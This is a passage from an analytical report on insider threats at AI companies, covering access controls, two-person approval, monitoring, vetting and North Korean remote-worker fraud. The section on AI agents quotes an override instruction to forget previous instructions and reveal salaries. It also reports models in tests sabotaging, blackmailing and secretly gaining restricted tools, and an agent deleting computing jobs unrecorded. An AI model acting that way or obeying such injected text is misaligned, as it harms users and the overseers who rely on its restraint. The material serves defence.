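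In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him on five others. Investigators never recovered his encrypted messages to Binasaker, so there was no direct evidence that he had passed on what he looked up. But the trial judge found "a significant amount of circumstantial evidence", such as the timing of the lookups and the payments. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000.

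The appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but threw out the sentence, and he left prison in June 2025. In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one conviction, for faking an invoice while FBI agents waited downstairs, because prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco for something he did in Seattle. The ruling left his other convictions in place, including the one for acting as a foreign agent (Miami Herald's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*).

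At the sentencing, a woman testified that the Saudi authorities had detained and tortured her brother, a Red Cross worker, over a satirical Twitter account. He has since disappeared. Her testimony shows what can happen to someone a government identifies. In recounting it, the appeals court did not say how the authorities identified him, so its account doesn't show that either employee revealed his identity.

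Neither man was a support agent, but they used the kind of tool that support agents use. AI companies hold more revealing material than Twitter did in 2015. An email address helps a government find a critic who has already spoken in public, while chat records could reveal people who have only asked a chatbot how to leave the country or whether a protest is safe. A support agent or reviewer who can read chats linked to users' names is therefore an attractive recruit, though no public case shows that a government has recruited one.

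### The contractor nobody recruited

Insiders can also misuse the same tools without outside encouragement. On 2 November 2017, a contractor on Twitter's trust-and-safety team deactivated President Donald Trump's account shortly after a user reported it. It was the contractor's last day after about four months there. He started the process and left the building, and the account was down for 11 minutes.

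The contractor later called the deactivation a mistake and said he hadn't expected the account to go down. "I didn't break any rules," he said in an interview quoted in NPR's *Man who deactivated Trump’s Twitter account* (2017). No one seems to have deceived or paid him. A background check probably wouldn't have predicted what he did, since one friend said he had seemed happy in the job and another said he wasn't passionate about politics.

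A former senior employee told BuzzFeed News that hundreds of people at Twitter could deactivate accounts with one click. The company had discussed requiring two people to act together on prominent accounts but had never built the feature.

Twitter then restricted access to national leaders' accounts to a much smaller group of staff. When the hackers phoned Twitter staff in July 2020, they took over the account of Biden, who was then only a candidate, but not Trump's. Menn and colleagues suggest that the restriction may have protected Trump's account.

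## Limiting what one person can see or change

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This principle, least privilege, limits the damage from a mistake or an abuse. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer people could have caused the problem. Twitter applied the principle more than forty years later when it restricted who could access national leaders' accounts.

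Somebody still has to decide which permissions each job needs, and companies tend to grant too many because a missing permission stops work immediately, while a surplus one usually causes no trouble for years. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers, who used 4 per cent of them over 90 days. Oso sells software for limiting the permissions of AI agents, so it benefits from reporting a large gap between permissions granted and used. Much of that gap comes from people who never opened the application. Active workers used 17 per cent of their permissions, and some of the rest were presumably for emergencies. But even if these workers needed three times as many permissions as they used, about half would still be surplus.

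### From a job title to an open ticket

Most companies start by giving people access according to their jobs. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) describes a system in which an administrator lists the operations each role may perform and assigns people to roles. When someone attempts an operation, the software checks whether their current role allows it. In one of the paper's examples, a bank teller and an accounting supervisor need to read and write the same files, but the teller may only record deposits and the supervisor may make corrections. A chatbot company could likewise let a support agent resend a receipt without giving them access to the whole billing database.

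Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought assigning permissions by role was the only logical choice for an organisation with high turnover, because removing someone from a role takes away all the permissions it gave them in one step. This should suit data-labelling vendors, provided the vendor tells its client who has left.

Roles limit access only coarsely, though. Everyone in a role has the same access at all hours and to every customer, so roles don't stop a bribed support agent from misusing the access the job requires. People who change jobs also tend to keep their old permissions, which Martin and Mercer call privilege creep. Ali Alzabarah may have been an example, since his job at Twitter gave him no reason to open users' accounts.

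Access that expires prevents staff from keeping permissions after they need them. Google's account of its own systems, last updated in June 2024, describes engineers who are eligible for a powerful role but don't hold it. To get the role, an engineer must give a reason and a second authorised person must approve the request. The access then lapses, typically in less than a day. If she needs the role on four days a year, someone who steals her login on a random day will probably gain little access. Expiry gives much less protection against an insider with a genuine reason to ask, who can misuse the access before it lapses. It also wouldn't have stopped the contractor who deactivated Donald Trump's account, because his permission was valid until he left the building.

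For support staff, a better approach is to tie access to an open ticket, the record of a customer's request for help. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, suggests introducing this in stages. At first, only agents with an open ticket can see customer records. Later, they can see only the record of the customer named in the ticket, then only the relevant part of it, for a limited time and with the customer's approval. The software has to check that the ticket exists and belongs to the customer whose record the agent requests. If agents only have to type a reason in a text box, they can enter any plausible ticket number.

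Suppose agents may open a customer's record only when handling a ticket from that customer, and criminals bribe ten agents who each handle 40 tickets a day. Over 100 working days, the ten can copy 40,000 records without breaking the rule if every ticket comes from a different customer. Without the rule, an agent who opened a record every ten seconds through an eight-hour shift would get through 2,880 a day, or nearly 2.9 million for the group over the 100 days. The rule therefore cuts the theft by a factor of 72 but still leaves a breach large enough to make the news. To reduce it further, the company has to show agents less of each record.

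The control works much better against someone who wants one particular person's data. If the company has 1,000 agents and assigns tickets at random, the ten bribed agents see 1 per cent of them. A government looking for one critic's chats would need the critic to ask for help and the ticket to go to a bribed agent. It could instead file tickets in the critic's name until a bribed agent received one, which would take about 100 attempts on average.

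Requiring the customer's consent blocks that trick, if the request for consent goes to the real customer. A button in the customer's own logged-in app is much stronger protection than a box that the agent ticks after a phone call, since a corrupt agent will tick the box. But a customer who has lost access to her account can't press the button, and impostors imitate this kind of request. Consent is also useless for investigating abuse, because a user who is planning a crime will refuse. Companies therefore need to give investigators a way to proceed without consent, and anyone who can use it can avoid asking the customer.

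### Two people for one change

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended locks that need two keys, an idea they credited to the computer scientist Roger Needham, who raised it in 1973. If different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons.

Accountants had long divided transactions between people, so that whoever orders the goods doesn't also pay the bill. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, made this separation of duties a central part of their model of commercial computer security. They argued that businesses often care more about preventing unauthorised changes to their data than about keeping it secret.

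A company can separate duties by person or by transaction. Ferraiolo and Kuhn call a rule static if nobody who can start a payment can ever approve one, and dynamic if the same person can do both, but never for the same payment. They point out that a static rule may be so rigid that it costs more than the fraud it prevents. A team of four prompt engineers could hardly work under a static rule, but under a dynamic one each could approve the others' edits.

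Two-person approval reduces risk much less when approvers don't read every request. Suppose each of two people has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the other, and a corrupt proposer always submits a bad change. If honest approvers catch every bad change, one gets through only when both people are corrupt. The probability of that is 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of the risk with no approver. But if the second person approves half of all requests without reading them, the probability rises to about 0.5 per cent, which is half the risk with no approver.

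| What the second person does | Chance that a bad change gets through |
|---|---|
| There is no second person | 1% |
| Reads everything and recognises every bad change | 0.01% |
| Approves half unread, recognises every bad change in the rest | about 0.5% |
| Approves half unread, recognises half the bad changes in the rest | about 0.75% |
| Approves everything, and the proposer chose them for that reason | 1% |

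Corruption hardly matters in most of these rows. Approval fails mainly because honest reviewers don't read carefully, so a company gains more from improving its reviews than from screening its reviewers. The situation in the last row is easy to avoid by having software choose the approver. The assumption that the two people are independent would also be wrong if they shared a grievance or were paid by the same outsider, which is a reason to choose the approver from another team.

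Some approvers read the request and still feel unable to refuse. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer facing a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They write that the system has little value unless people can actually say no, and suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards or having someone independent audit a share of approvals.

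### How carefully reviewers read

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how people review system prompts. The nearest evidence comes from software engineers, who routinely read each other's code before it goes live. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises an earlier experiment in which developers reviewing a code change often missed a well-known, easily detectable security flaw. When the researchers told other developers that the change contained a flaw, a significant portion of them found it. Many reviewers evidently had the skill to catch the flaw but weren't looking for it.

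In *Less is More*, Braz and Aeberhard (2022) ran an experiment with 150 people, most of whom had at least three years' professional experience. Asking code reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the change under review. If this carries over to prompt edits, a company should ask the approver one specific question, such as whether the edit could slant answers in someone's favour, rather than require a long form. However, participants in an experiment may follow such a request more faithfully than a tired colleague who has already reviewed many edits that week.

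AI is also increasing the amount of work to review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these changes, 61 per cent had no recorded review, and 59 per cent of the rest had only AI reviewers. About 16 per cent of all the changes had a recorded human reviewer.

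Within projects that received both AI-written and human-written changes, people reviewed the two at similar rates, about 30 per cent and 31 per cent respectively, but their comments differed. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were commands to an AI agent, such as to fix something, compared with under 2 per cent on human-written changes. The remaining comments included short replies like "thanks", so even these figures overstate how much reviewing took place. Volunteer projects may also be laxer than a company with paying customers.

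*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they were more likely to withhold approval from a change they were still unsure about if AI, rather than a person, had written it. The GitHub records give some reason to doubt these self-reports.

The pressure is probably greater inside AI companies. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. They argue that approving such work without understanding it is meaningless. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If those people can't, development of that piece stops until they can. Bodkin and colleagues designed these audits for research code, but auditing prompts would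 take even less work, since an auditor could show an approver last week's edit and ask what it was for. They also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked the computer's work more, so the prospect of an audit might also improve the reviews that auditors never check.

### Where the controls fit AI work

System prompts fit these controls best. Barrett and colleagues describe how to update the settings of a group of web servers, and nearly all of their method also works for prompts. Engineers keep the file in version-control software, and a colleague reviews each change. An automated system then sends the new version to a few servers, checks that they still work, and updates the rest. A prompt edit could go to 1 per cent of conversations while a program compares the answers with those from the old prompt. Barrett and colleagues also recommend a digital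 signature, kept separate from the system that distributes the file. If the servers refuse any unsigned prompt, and the signing software signs only what a second person has approved, an employee can't get around the review by changing the live file directly.

The signature should cover all the text the model receives, including old instructions that other code brings back. xAI said that old instructions were brought back this way in Grok in July 2025. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a similar check on the company's software and settings. The check applies whether an employee is malicious, has lost control of their account or got access by accident.

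Editing should arguably be restricted much more tightly than reading. Barrett and colleagues observe that when many engineers can read the source code, it is harder for one of them to add something inappropriate unnoticed. The same should be true of a system prompt, since someone is more likely to notice a strange sentence if more people can read it.

Classifier settings fit nearly as well, because their effects are measurable. An approver who can't judge whether a threshold should be 0.7 or 0.8 can still understand that the change would let through 40 more of 1,000 test attacks. Exemptions need extra care. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access unless a rule permits it, because mistakes in such a system are easy to notice. A tester whose exemption lapses too early will quickly complain, but nobody complains when an exemption spreads too far, which is how Anthropic's feedback platforms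 went eleven months without working classifiers. An exemption that names a person, a task and an end date can't easily spread to 50,000 contractors. If Anthropic's exemption had expired every 30 days, somebody would have had to renew it about eleven times and might have asked what it covered.

These controls mostly don't work for training labels. Clark and Wilson's model drew on bookkeeping, where an auditor can count the stock and compare it with the ledger, but there is no equivalent way to verify a rater's preference for one answer over another. A second rater may disagree with the first, but that doesn't show which of them is right. Least privilege also helps little, because a rater who sees one comparison at a time and can't choose which one already has almost the least access the job allows. Separation of duties is still useful for the rating instructions and for quality checks, since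 nobody should assess a batch they labelled themselves.

Trust-and-safety verdicts have the same weakness, since two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a novelist's question about poisons breaks the rules. But a company can quickly reverse a mistaken suspension, while it can't remove the effect of one bad label from a trained model. For most accounts, a single reviewer and a working appeals process are probably enough. A second reviewer is worth the delay for prominent accounts and for any decision to pass a user's chats to the police.

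A company can require a ticket before a support agent opens a stored chat, and a case number before an investigator does. These requirements don't restrict raters, who are assigned to read whatever the software sends them and can copy what they see. Saltzer and Schroeder called controls on information after its release "putting strings on information" and found them rare and incomplete. They are still incomplete, because a company can disable copying and printing on a contractor's screen but can't stop the contractor from photographing it with a phone. The only way to protect details a rater doesn't need to see is to remove them before anyone reads the chat or to use summaries such as Clio's.

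### Speed, workarounds and emergencies

The staff time needed for approvals depends almost entirely on how many actions require them. A support operation with 500 agents, each handling 40 tickets a day, handles 20,000 tickets daily. If 5 per cent of them involve something sensitive, such as moving an account to a new email address, and each approval takes three minutes, approvals take 50 hours a day. That is the work of about six full-time people, or a little over 1 per cent of the staff. If every ticket needed approval, the company would need 125 full-time approvers, and they would soon stop reading the requests.

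Staff work around controls that get in their way. Barrett and colleagues warn that people who lack a proper place to test their changes will test them on the live product. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be easy enough that people apply it "routinely and automatically". A prompt engineer who waits two days for approval of a spelling correction will learn to bundle ten edits into one request, and the reviewer will pay less attention to the tenth than to the first. Some exceptions are official. Google says its software checks can slow early development and experiments that involve no sensitive data, so some programs always run without them.

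Emergencies are harder to plan for. If a company's chatbot is praising Hitler, for example, the company can't wait for a second person to approve the fix. Engineers call emergency access that skips the normal checks "breakglass", after fire alarms. Barrett and colleagues would give it to very few people, monitor every use and test it regularly, and would allow one version only from particular locked rooms. At Google, the engineer's own team typically reviews each use afterwards. Close colleagues are well placed to notice when someone keeps using emergency access to open something they don't need. If people use breakglass every week, the normal tools usually lack something, and people are routinely using emergency access to get round the rules.

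Google goes further for its most critical services and requires a second person's approval even in an emergency. The one exception is when a fault has locked its engineers out. One person may then act alone, using keys kept offline in tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the whole session.

An AI company can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring two people to put new text in front of users, at any hour, while letting one person on duty switch off a bot or restore the last approved prompt. The worst result of either action is an hour without the product or with yesterday's version of it. An insider could still abuse the off switch to disrupt the service, as the contractor who deactivated Trump's account did, but that kind of damage is obvious and brief.

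### Giving the job to an AI agent

A company could more radically limit what staff can see by employing fewer of them. An AI agent can already reset passwords and answer billing questions. If it resolved nine-tenths of the tickets, staff would open about a tenth as many records, and criminals would have fewer people to bribe. An agent has no debts, has no family that criminals could threaten, and doesn't copy records to sell.

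However, the agent now holds the privilege. Oso warns that most companies let agents inherit the permissions of the people they work for, including permissions those people never used. An employee may never have noticed that she could export the whole customer database, but an agent that tries every available route to finish a task might well find that permission.

Outsiders can deceive an agent too. Martin and Mercer give the example of someone slipping in an instruction to forget all previous instructions and reveal the senior managers' salaries. Suppose an attempt to fool a support agent works once in 1,000 tries. A program that makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Human agents differ in which tricks they fall for, but a trick that works on an AI agent will probably work on every copy until the company notices. But the company can run the same 3,000 attempts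 itself before release. Nobody can test a human recruit that thoroughly, while Martin and Mercer point out that a model can take any number of automated tests very quickly.

The agent may also do harm without an outsider being involved. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a misaligned model fits the usual definition of an insider risk, because it has authorised access and can use it to do damage. They list behaviour that researchers have seen in tests, including sabotage, blackmail and secretly gaining access to restricted tools. Most US government rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover a model with the same access. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models in realistic conditions, monitor them continuously and limit what they can do if testing and monitoring both fail.

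They call the risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. That overstates the similarity, mostly for reasons that Martin and Mercer give. Benign intentions are central to trusting a person, but it is much less clear what they would mean for a model, which may give a misleading answer because an instruction was ambiguous. Vetting looks for criminal records, debts and dangerous friends. A model has none of these, and the nearest equivalents are test results and information about its training data. A person can also go to prison, while it is unclear who would be held responsible for what a model does. Martin and Mercer describe the evidence on insiders, human and artificial, as flimsy.

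Pistillo and colleagues concede that what a model does in a contrived test may not happen in ordinary use. Real incidents have made that less reassuring. In one, an agent at Anthropic deleted many computing jobs while nothing was recording its actions. Such an agent's access matters more than whether to call it an insider, and a company can control that access without determining what the agent intended.

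The older controls therefore apply to AI systems better than the comparison between human and AI minds does. Martin and Mercer expect AI systems to have wider access than people, since companies deploy them to process more data. This is true of an agent that analyses a whole company's files, but a support agent needs only one customer's record at a time. The software can give it a key to that record when the conversation starts and withdraw the key when it ends. Someone who fools the agent then gets only that customer's data and has to fool it again to get another's.

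Two-person approval may offer less protection when both parties are copies of the same model. A sentence that tricks one copy into proposing a refund may also trick the other into approving it. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other's work. This should help, though models trained on similar text may share weaknesses. For irreversible actions, the second party should probably still be a person, and the evidence on code review suggests keeping such actions rare enough for that person to read each one.

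Replacing support staff with an AI agent also gives more power to whoever writes the agent's instructions. A prompt engineer who could previously slant a chatbot's answers could now tell the system that handles every account to skip an identity check. Martin and Mercer warn of "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers gradually alter a system's instructions until it behaves differently. A dishonest edit could go unnoticed among those changes. A company that replaces 500 support agents with one AI agent has 500 fewer people who could misuse their access, but an unreviewed edit to the agent's prompt can do more harm than any one of them could have.

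## Monitoring, vetting and the treatment of staff

Even if a company limits access tightly, support agents have to open some customers' records and reviewers have to read some private chats. The company also needs a way to notice when staff do this for the wrong reasons, and it can try to hire and keep people who won't.

### Logs, comparisons and planted records

Detection usually starts with an audit log, which records who opened or changed what, and when. Ideally, staff can't alter it. Nobody can read millions of entries, so software searches them for patterns. The simplest method is to count how often someone does something. In 2025 Rippling, which sells human resources software, sued its competitor Deel, alleging that Deel had a spy on Rippling's staff. According to Rippling, the employee searched the company's systems for "Deel" an average of 23 times a day over four months, and its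 security team noticed the unusual activity.

Counting how many records staff open can miss people who open only a few or whose job is to open many, as the Twitter and Coinbase cases suggest. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler method that Google has used since 2018. The software turns facts about an employee, such as their role, team and meetings, into a list of numbers, and facts about a document or database, chiefly who else has opened it, into another list. Training makes the two lists more similar for accesses that happened and less similar for made-up pairings of employees and files. A new access gets a high anomaly score if its two lists are very different, which means that people in that job rarely open that kind of file. The software needs no examples of past crimes, which is useful because companies have few.

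To test the detection system, Google asked fifteen employees to act as malicious insiders and look for secrets outside their normal work, such as plans for unreleased hardware or AI research. Analysts who investigated the ten highest-ranked people each day, in a company of more than 100,000, would have found three or four of the fifteen. That is a lot for so little work, but they would have missed most of the volunteers, and the researchers assumed that analysts would recognise every attacker they investigated.

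The test also suited the method, because the volunteers had to go outside their own work. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect misuse that looks like someone's everyday activity, and that includes much of the misuse open to intermediate-privilege staff, such as lingering over an assigned chat. Facade also ignores unusual access when several people with similar colleagues do something similar at about the same time, because they probably have a business reason. This greatly reduces false alarms, but ten bribed agents on one team might look like people starting a new project.

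Widespread misuse in the training data can also cause such a system to classify misuse as normal. When the researchers copied the simulated attacks into the training data a few times, Facade still found some of them, but with 256 copies it did worse than chance. A detector trained on Ring's logs from 2017, when staff could watch any customer's videos, might have classified watching strangers' videos as normal work.

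Planted records can catch misuse that looks ordinary. Rippling wrote a letter, intended for Deel's senior leaders, implying that a channel called "d-defectors" in Rippling's internal chat system held messages Deel would want to see. The channel was empty, and nobody else had a reason to look for it, so a search for it from inside Rippling would connect the searcher to Deel. *The alleged Deel spy just admitted to passing along company secrets* (Morse, 2025) reports that the accused employee, Keith O'Brien, later said in an affidavit that Deel had paid him for information, including $6,000 in one month. Deel did not immediately answer Fortune's request for comment.

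A support desk could use the same idea by inventing customers, giving each one a working phone number, and filing tickets in their names. If one ticket in 200 were fake, an agent who handled 40 a day would open one about every five working days. Opening it wouldn't be evidence of wrongdoing, but if a scammer later called that number, the company would know that somebody had copied the record and could look up the few people who had seen it. This might have exposed the bribed agents at Coinbase, but it wouldn't catch someone who reads private chats without sharing them.

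### Reports from other people

Much misuse comes to light because someone reports it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collected 2,402 cases of fraud by staff for its 2026 report. Tips exposed 43 per cent of them, and employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, according to Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening* (2026). Employees therefore exposed nearly a quarter of all the cases. Customers supplied another 21 per cent of the tips and vendors 11 per cent, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. These cases mostly involve stolen money or goods, which other people are more likely to notice than a dishonest rating.

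Organisations with a formal reporting channel detected fraud after a median of 11 months and lost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at those without one. Organisations with such channels are probably better run in other ways, so the channel may explain only part of the difference.

Security Management reports that trained employees were more likely than untrained ones to report suspicious activity, at 71 per cent compared with 29 per cent, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. The two figures add up to 100, so they may be each group's share of all reports rather than its rate of reporting. If so, they could mean only that most reports came from companies that train their staff.

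Tips about a rater who works alone at home would have to come from a project lead, a customer or someone in the same group chat, and those people need to know where to report their concerns. An AI company that opens its reporting channel only to its own employees excludes most of the people who could report on its contractors.

### Why test scores may not hold at work

Few researchers can get real company logs, so many test their insider-threat detectors on the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, which contains artificial records of logins, emails, web visits and file use. They often report an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and has a maximum of 1. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder dataset, created by having AI agents play the staff of a 20-person organisation for a month. Existing detectors averaged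 an F1 score of 0.83 on this dataset, compared with 0.99 on the CERT data.

The honest workers in the CERT data follow repetitive rules, so an attacker stands out. Kantchelian and colleagues expect false alarms to be more common in a real company, where honest people behave unpredictably. Even on the CERT data, detectors often wrongly flag about 1 per cent of activity, a rate the researchers consider unacceptable at Google.

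The newer data set may still be too easy, because about 5 billion of its 25 billion log entries belong to attacks, a far higher share than any working company would see. A detector that caught 90 per cent of the attack entries and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would get an F1 score of 0.93 on this data set. With the same error rates, it would score 0.08 on a workforce of 10,000 with five offenders.

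The CERT data also contain no deception by phone, which is a serious gap for anyone protecting a support desk. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulated 51 days at a company with three insiders and tested ten language models as investigators. In one scenario, an attacker phones an employee and then logs in to that employee's account, so the log shows only the victim's name. The weaker models detected the attack but attributed it to the victim. A company that made this mistake would punish the employee who could best describe the caller. Models with equally accurate final verdicts also differed about a hundredfold in how many false alarms they raised while sorting the records, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a model.

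### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, five of whom are misusing their access. A detector catches 90 per cent of offenders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. On average it flags 4.5 offenders and about 100 innocent people, so an investigator who treated a flag as proof would be wrong about 96 per cent of the time. As with flagged chats, this happens because the innocent far outnumber the offenders, here by almost 2,000 to one.

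A second detector of the same quality can help enormously if its mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes of the first:

| Who gets investigated | Offenders | Innocent people | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone one detector flags | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Anyone both flag, with unrelated mistakes | about 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Anyone both flag, when the second repeats a third of the first's mistakes | about 4 | 33 | 11% |
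| Anyone either flags, with unrelated mistakes | about 5 | 199 | 2% |

It is hard to choose detectors whose mistakes are unrelated. A staff member who works nights from a relative's house may set off one alarm for odd hours and another for a strange location, and the two together provide little more evidence than one. Combining a log-based detector with a planted record or a colleague's report works better because these draw on different information.

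Requiring two signals also means missing some insiders. In Flynt's simulation, it made one of the three impossible to catch: a careless employee whose only unusual act was leaving a password in the description of a code change. A company could use different thresholds for different responses, since a single signal is enough to justify a friendly message asking someone to remove a password, but not an accusation of theft.

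The number of innocent people flagged also grows each time the detector runs. If it ran monthly and made its mistakes at random, about 11 per cent of honest staff, or more than 1,100 people, would be flagged at least once a year. In practice, the same people tend to be flagged repeatedly. Google's researchers found that rankings changed little from day to day, so in their test they waited at least seven days before investigating anyone again. An honest employee with unusual duties could still be investigated almost every week.

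### What a background check can find

Vetting is meant to keep offenders out. In the ACFE's cases, 88 per cent of fraudsters had passed a background check with no red flag, and 85 per cent were not known to have been disciplined for fraud before. Four per cent had a previous fraud conviction that the employer had missed or decided to overlook.

These numbers omit any fraud that checks prevented by keeping people out of the company, so they don't prove that checks are useless. They also don't show whether a red flag predicts fraud, which depends on what share of honest employees have one. If that share is 12 per cent, the same as among the fraudsters, a red flag doesn't help predict fraud.

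Background checks also miss misconduct that nobody recorded. Organisations referred 54 per cent of the ACFE's fraud cases to law enforcement, down from 69 per cent in 2008. Many of the organisations that made no referral thought their own discipline was enough or feared bad publicity. An employee who is quietly fired for copying customers' records can therefore pass the next company's check.

AI companies can check their own recruits but often rely on vendors to check contractors, as Anthropic did for the people on its feedback platforms. The vendor pays for the checks, while most of the harm from a bad hire falls on the client and its users. High turnover makes this worse, because a vendor that fills a post with a new freelancer every three months pays for sixteen checks over four years, while a company that keeps one employee in the post pays for one. A vendor under pressure to cut costs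 therefore has a reason to make each check cheaper, and a contract can counter this only if the client sometimes tests whether the checks took place.

### North Korean workers with American identities

Employers who run background checks assume that the person who applied is the person who does the work. North Korea has exploited this assumption on a large scale. Its workers apply for remote jobs using stolen American identities, and the employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States. A paid helper there plugs it in, often alongside many others in a "laptop farm", and attaches a device that lets the worker control it from abroad. One helper, named in court papers as Chapman, kept the laptops in her home, installed remote-access software and filled in identity forms for the workers (Fortune, 2025).

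In April 2026, a US court sentenced two men to 108 and 92 months in prison for running a scheme of this kind. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the scheme used at least 80 stolen identities to get work at more than 100 companies, earned North Korea more than $5 million and cost the companies at least $3 million. The department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* reports that a Ukrainian man received 60 months for selling stolen identities that North Koreans used to get jobs at 40 companies.

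The prosecutions haven't ended the practice. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against 14 people and the seizure of about 187 devices (*Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker*, 2026). Officers had searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. Prosecutors allege that two Americans helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states (Greig, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, 2026).

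When an applicant uses a stolen identity, a background check looks into the victim's past and comes back clean. GhanaWeb's *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* reports that some of the conspirators in the 100-company scheme allegedly used background-check firms to choose whose identities to steal. Stricter checks have led to more elaborate fraud. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that North Koreans now pay Americans to appear on camera, submit fingerprints and take urine tests in their place.

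North Korean operatives also apply for jobs outside programming. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes three suspected North Koreans at an Australian healthcare company and one in sales and marketing at another firm. The sales hire had worked there for 13 days and seemed to have taken the identity of a man whose name and photograph police had put online after arresting him. Investigators identified the healthcare workers partly from oddly worded bills they had submitted as proof of address, which someone could have noticed before they were hired.

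None of these cases involves a data-labelling vendor, but rating work is exposed to the same fraud because it is remote and the client may never meet the worker. The main aim seems to be wages. Spread over 100 companies, $5 million is only about $50,000 each, and many of the workers do the job they were hired for. Even so, the FBI says they "almost always exfiltrate data", because most have to record their screens to prove to their superiors that they are working. A rater who did this would copy every user conversation that appeared on the screen, even without planning to steal it. Some of these workers also pass the work to freelancers in other countries, so the person reading the chats might be someone neither the vendor nor the impostor's government had vetted.

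Some do steal deliberately. In early 2024, one of the scheme's overseas workers took export-controlled technical data from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

The FBI recommends checking identity throughout employment and combining weak signals, since no single sign is reliable. Live video verification makes impersonation harder, and employers can check the laptops they send out for remote-control devices. The FBI also warns that aggressive measures carry an unusually high risk of harming honest workers. Lists of banned names can block people whose identities North Korea stole.

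### Pay, insecurity and grievance

Raters and moderators often work on short contracts for modest pay, and some spend their days reading about violence, abuse or suicide. There is little evidence that these conditions make misuse more likely, though it is reasonable to expect that they would.

The evidence is strongest for financial pressure. In the ACFE's cases, 39 per cent of fraudsters were living beyond their means and 29 per cent had financial difficulties, but without the same figures for their honest colleagues, this doesn't show that money trouble caused the fraud. The behaviour of recruiters is perhaps better evidence, because experienced criminals seem to think that financial need makes people easier to recruit. According to the FBI, North Korean teams have worked out where online to find Americans under financial stress, and look for people who will do as asked without questions.

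Higher pay would not necessarily stop staff from taking bribes. Suppose a full-time rater earns $3 an hour more than she could elsewhere, or about $6,200 a year. If taking a bribe carries a 20 per cent chance of being caught and losing the job, her expected loss is about $1,250 in earnings over a year, or about $310 on a three-month contract. A $5,000 bribe is far larger than either. The chance of being caught would have to rise to about 80 per cent before a year's expected loss matched the bribe. Most people refuse bribes for reasons other than money, and prosecution would be far worse than losing a job. But the calculation suggests that better pay deters misuse mainly when the job is secure and detection works.

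Other ACFE findings show that comfortable positions don't prevent large frauds. People with more than ten years' service caused median losses of $200,000, compared with $50,000 for those in their first year. Owners and executives caused the largest median losses, at $475,000. These differences probably reflect the greater access and trust that come with seniority, so they don't show that security or good pay makes people dishonest.

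Disturbing material seems more likely to cause carelessness than malice. A moderator who has read graphic threats for six hours may start rushing through cases to finish the shift, which is an integrity problem even though nobody meant harm. Grievance is a more plausible route to sabotage. Most known computer saboteurs had first suffered a bad event at work, though most people who suffer one do nothing. One of OpenAI's raters on Project Lily says the instructions often contradict each other, and a rater who loses work for breaking one of two incompatible rules has a legitimate grievance.

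An official quoted by SC Magazine on a US Defense Department programme said that efforts to counter insider threats work best when they help people struggling with everyday stress. The claim fits the critical-path model's emphasis on early intervention, but it is based on experience and has no data behind it.

A large vendor could test whether treating staff better reduces leaks and careless work. It could choose half its sites at random, give staff there longer contracts, counselling and a fair appeal against suspension, and then compare how often staff in each half leaked planted records or failed quality checks. The sites should be chosen at random because a comparison between existing vendors could mislead, since those that treat people well may also hire more carefully and monitor better. Serious abuse is so rare that the experiment might need tens of thousands of workers to detect a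 difference, but carelessness is common enough to measure much sooner. Until someone runs such a test, decent treatment is easier to justify for its own sake than as a security measure.

### Watching staff without silencing them

The case for close monitoring is strongest where colleagues and managers can't see the work. A remote rater's screen may be the only place anyone could notice a problem. Ring's systems caught none of the known abuses at the company, whereas Facade found several real and previously unsuspected malicious events in its first weeks at Google.

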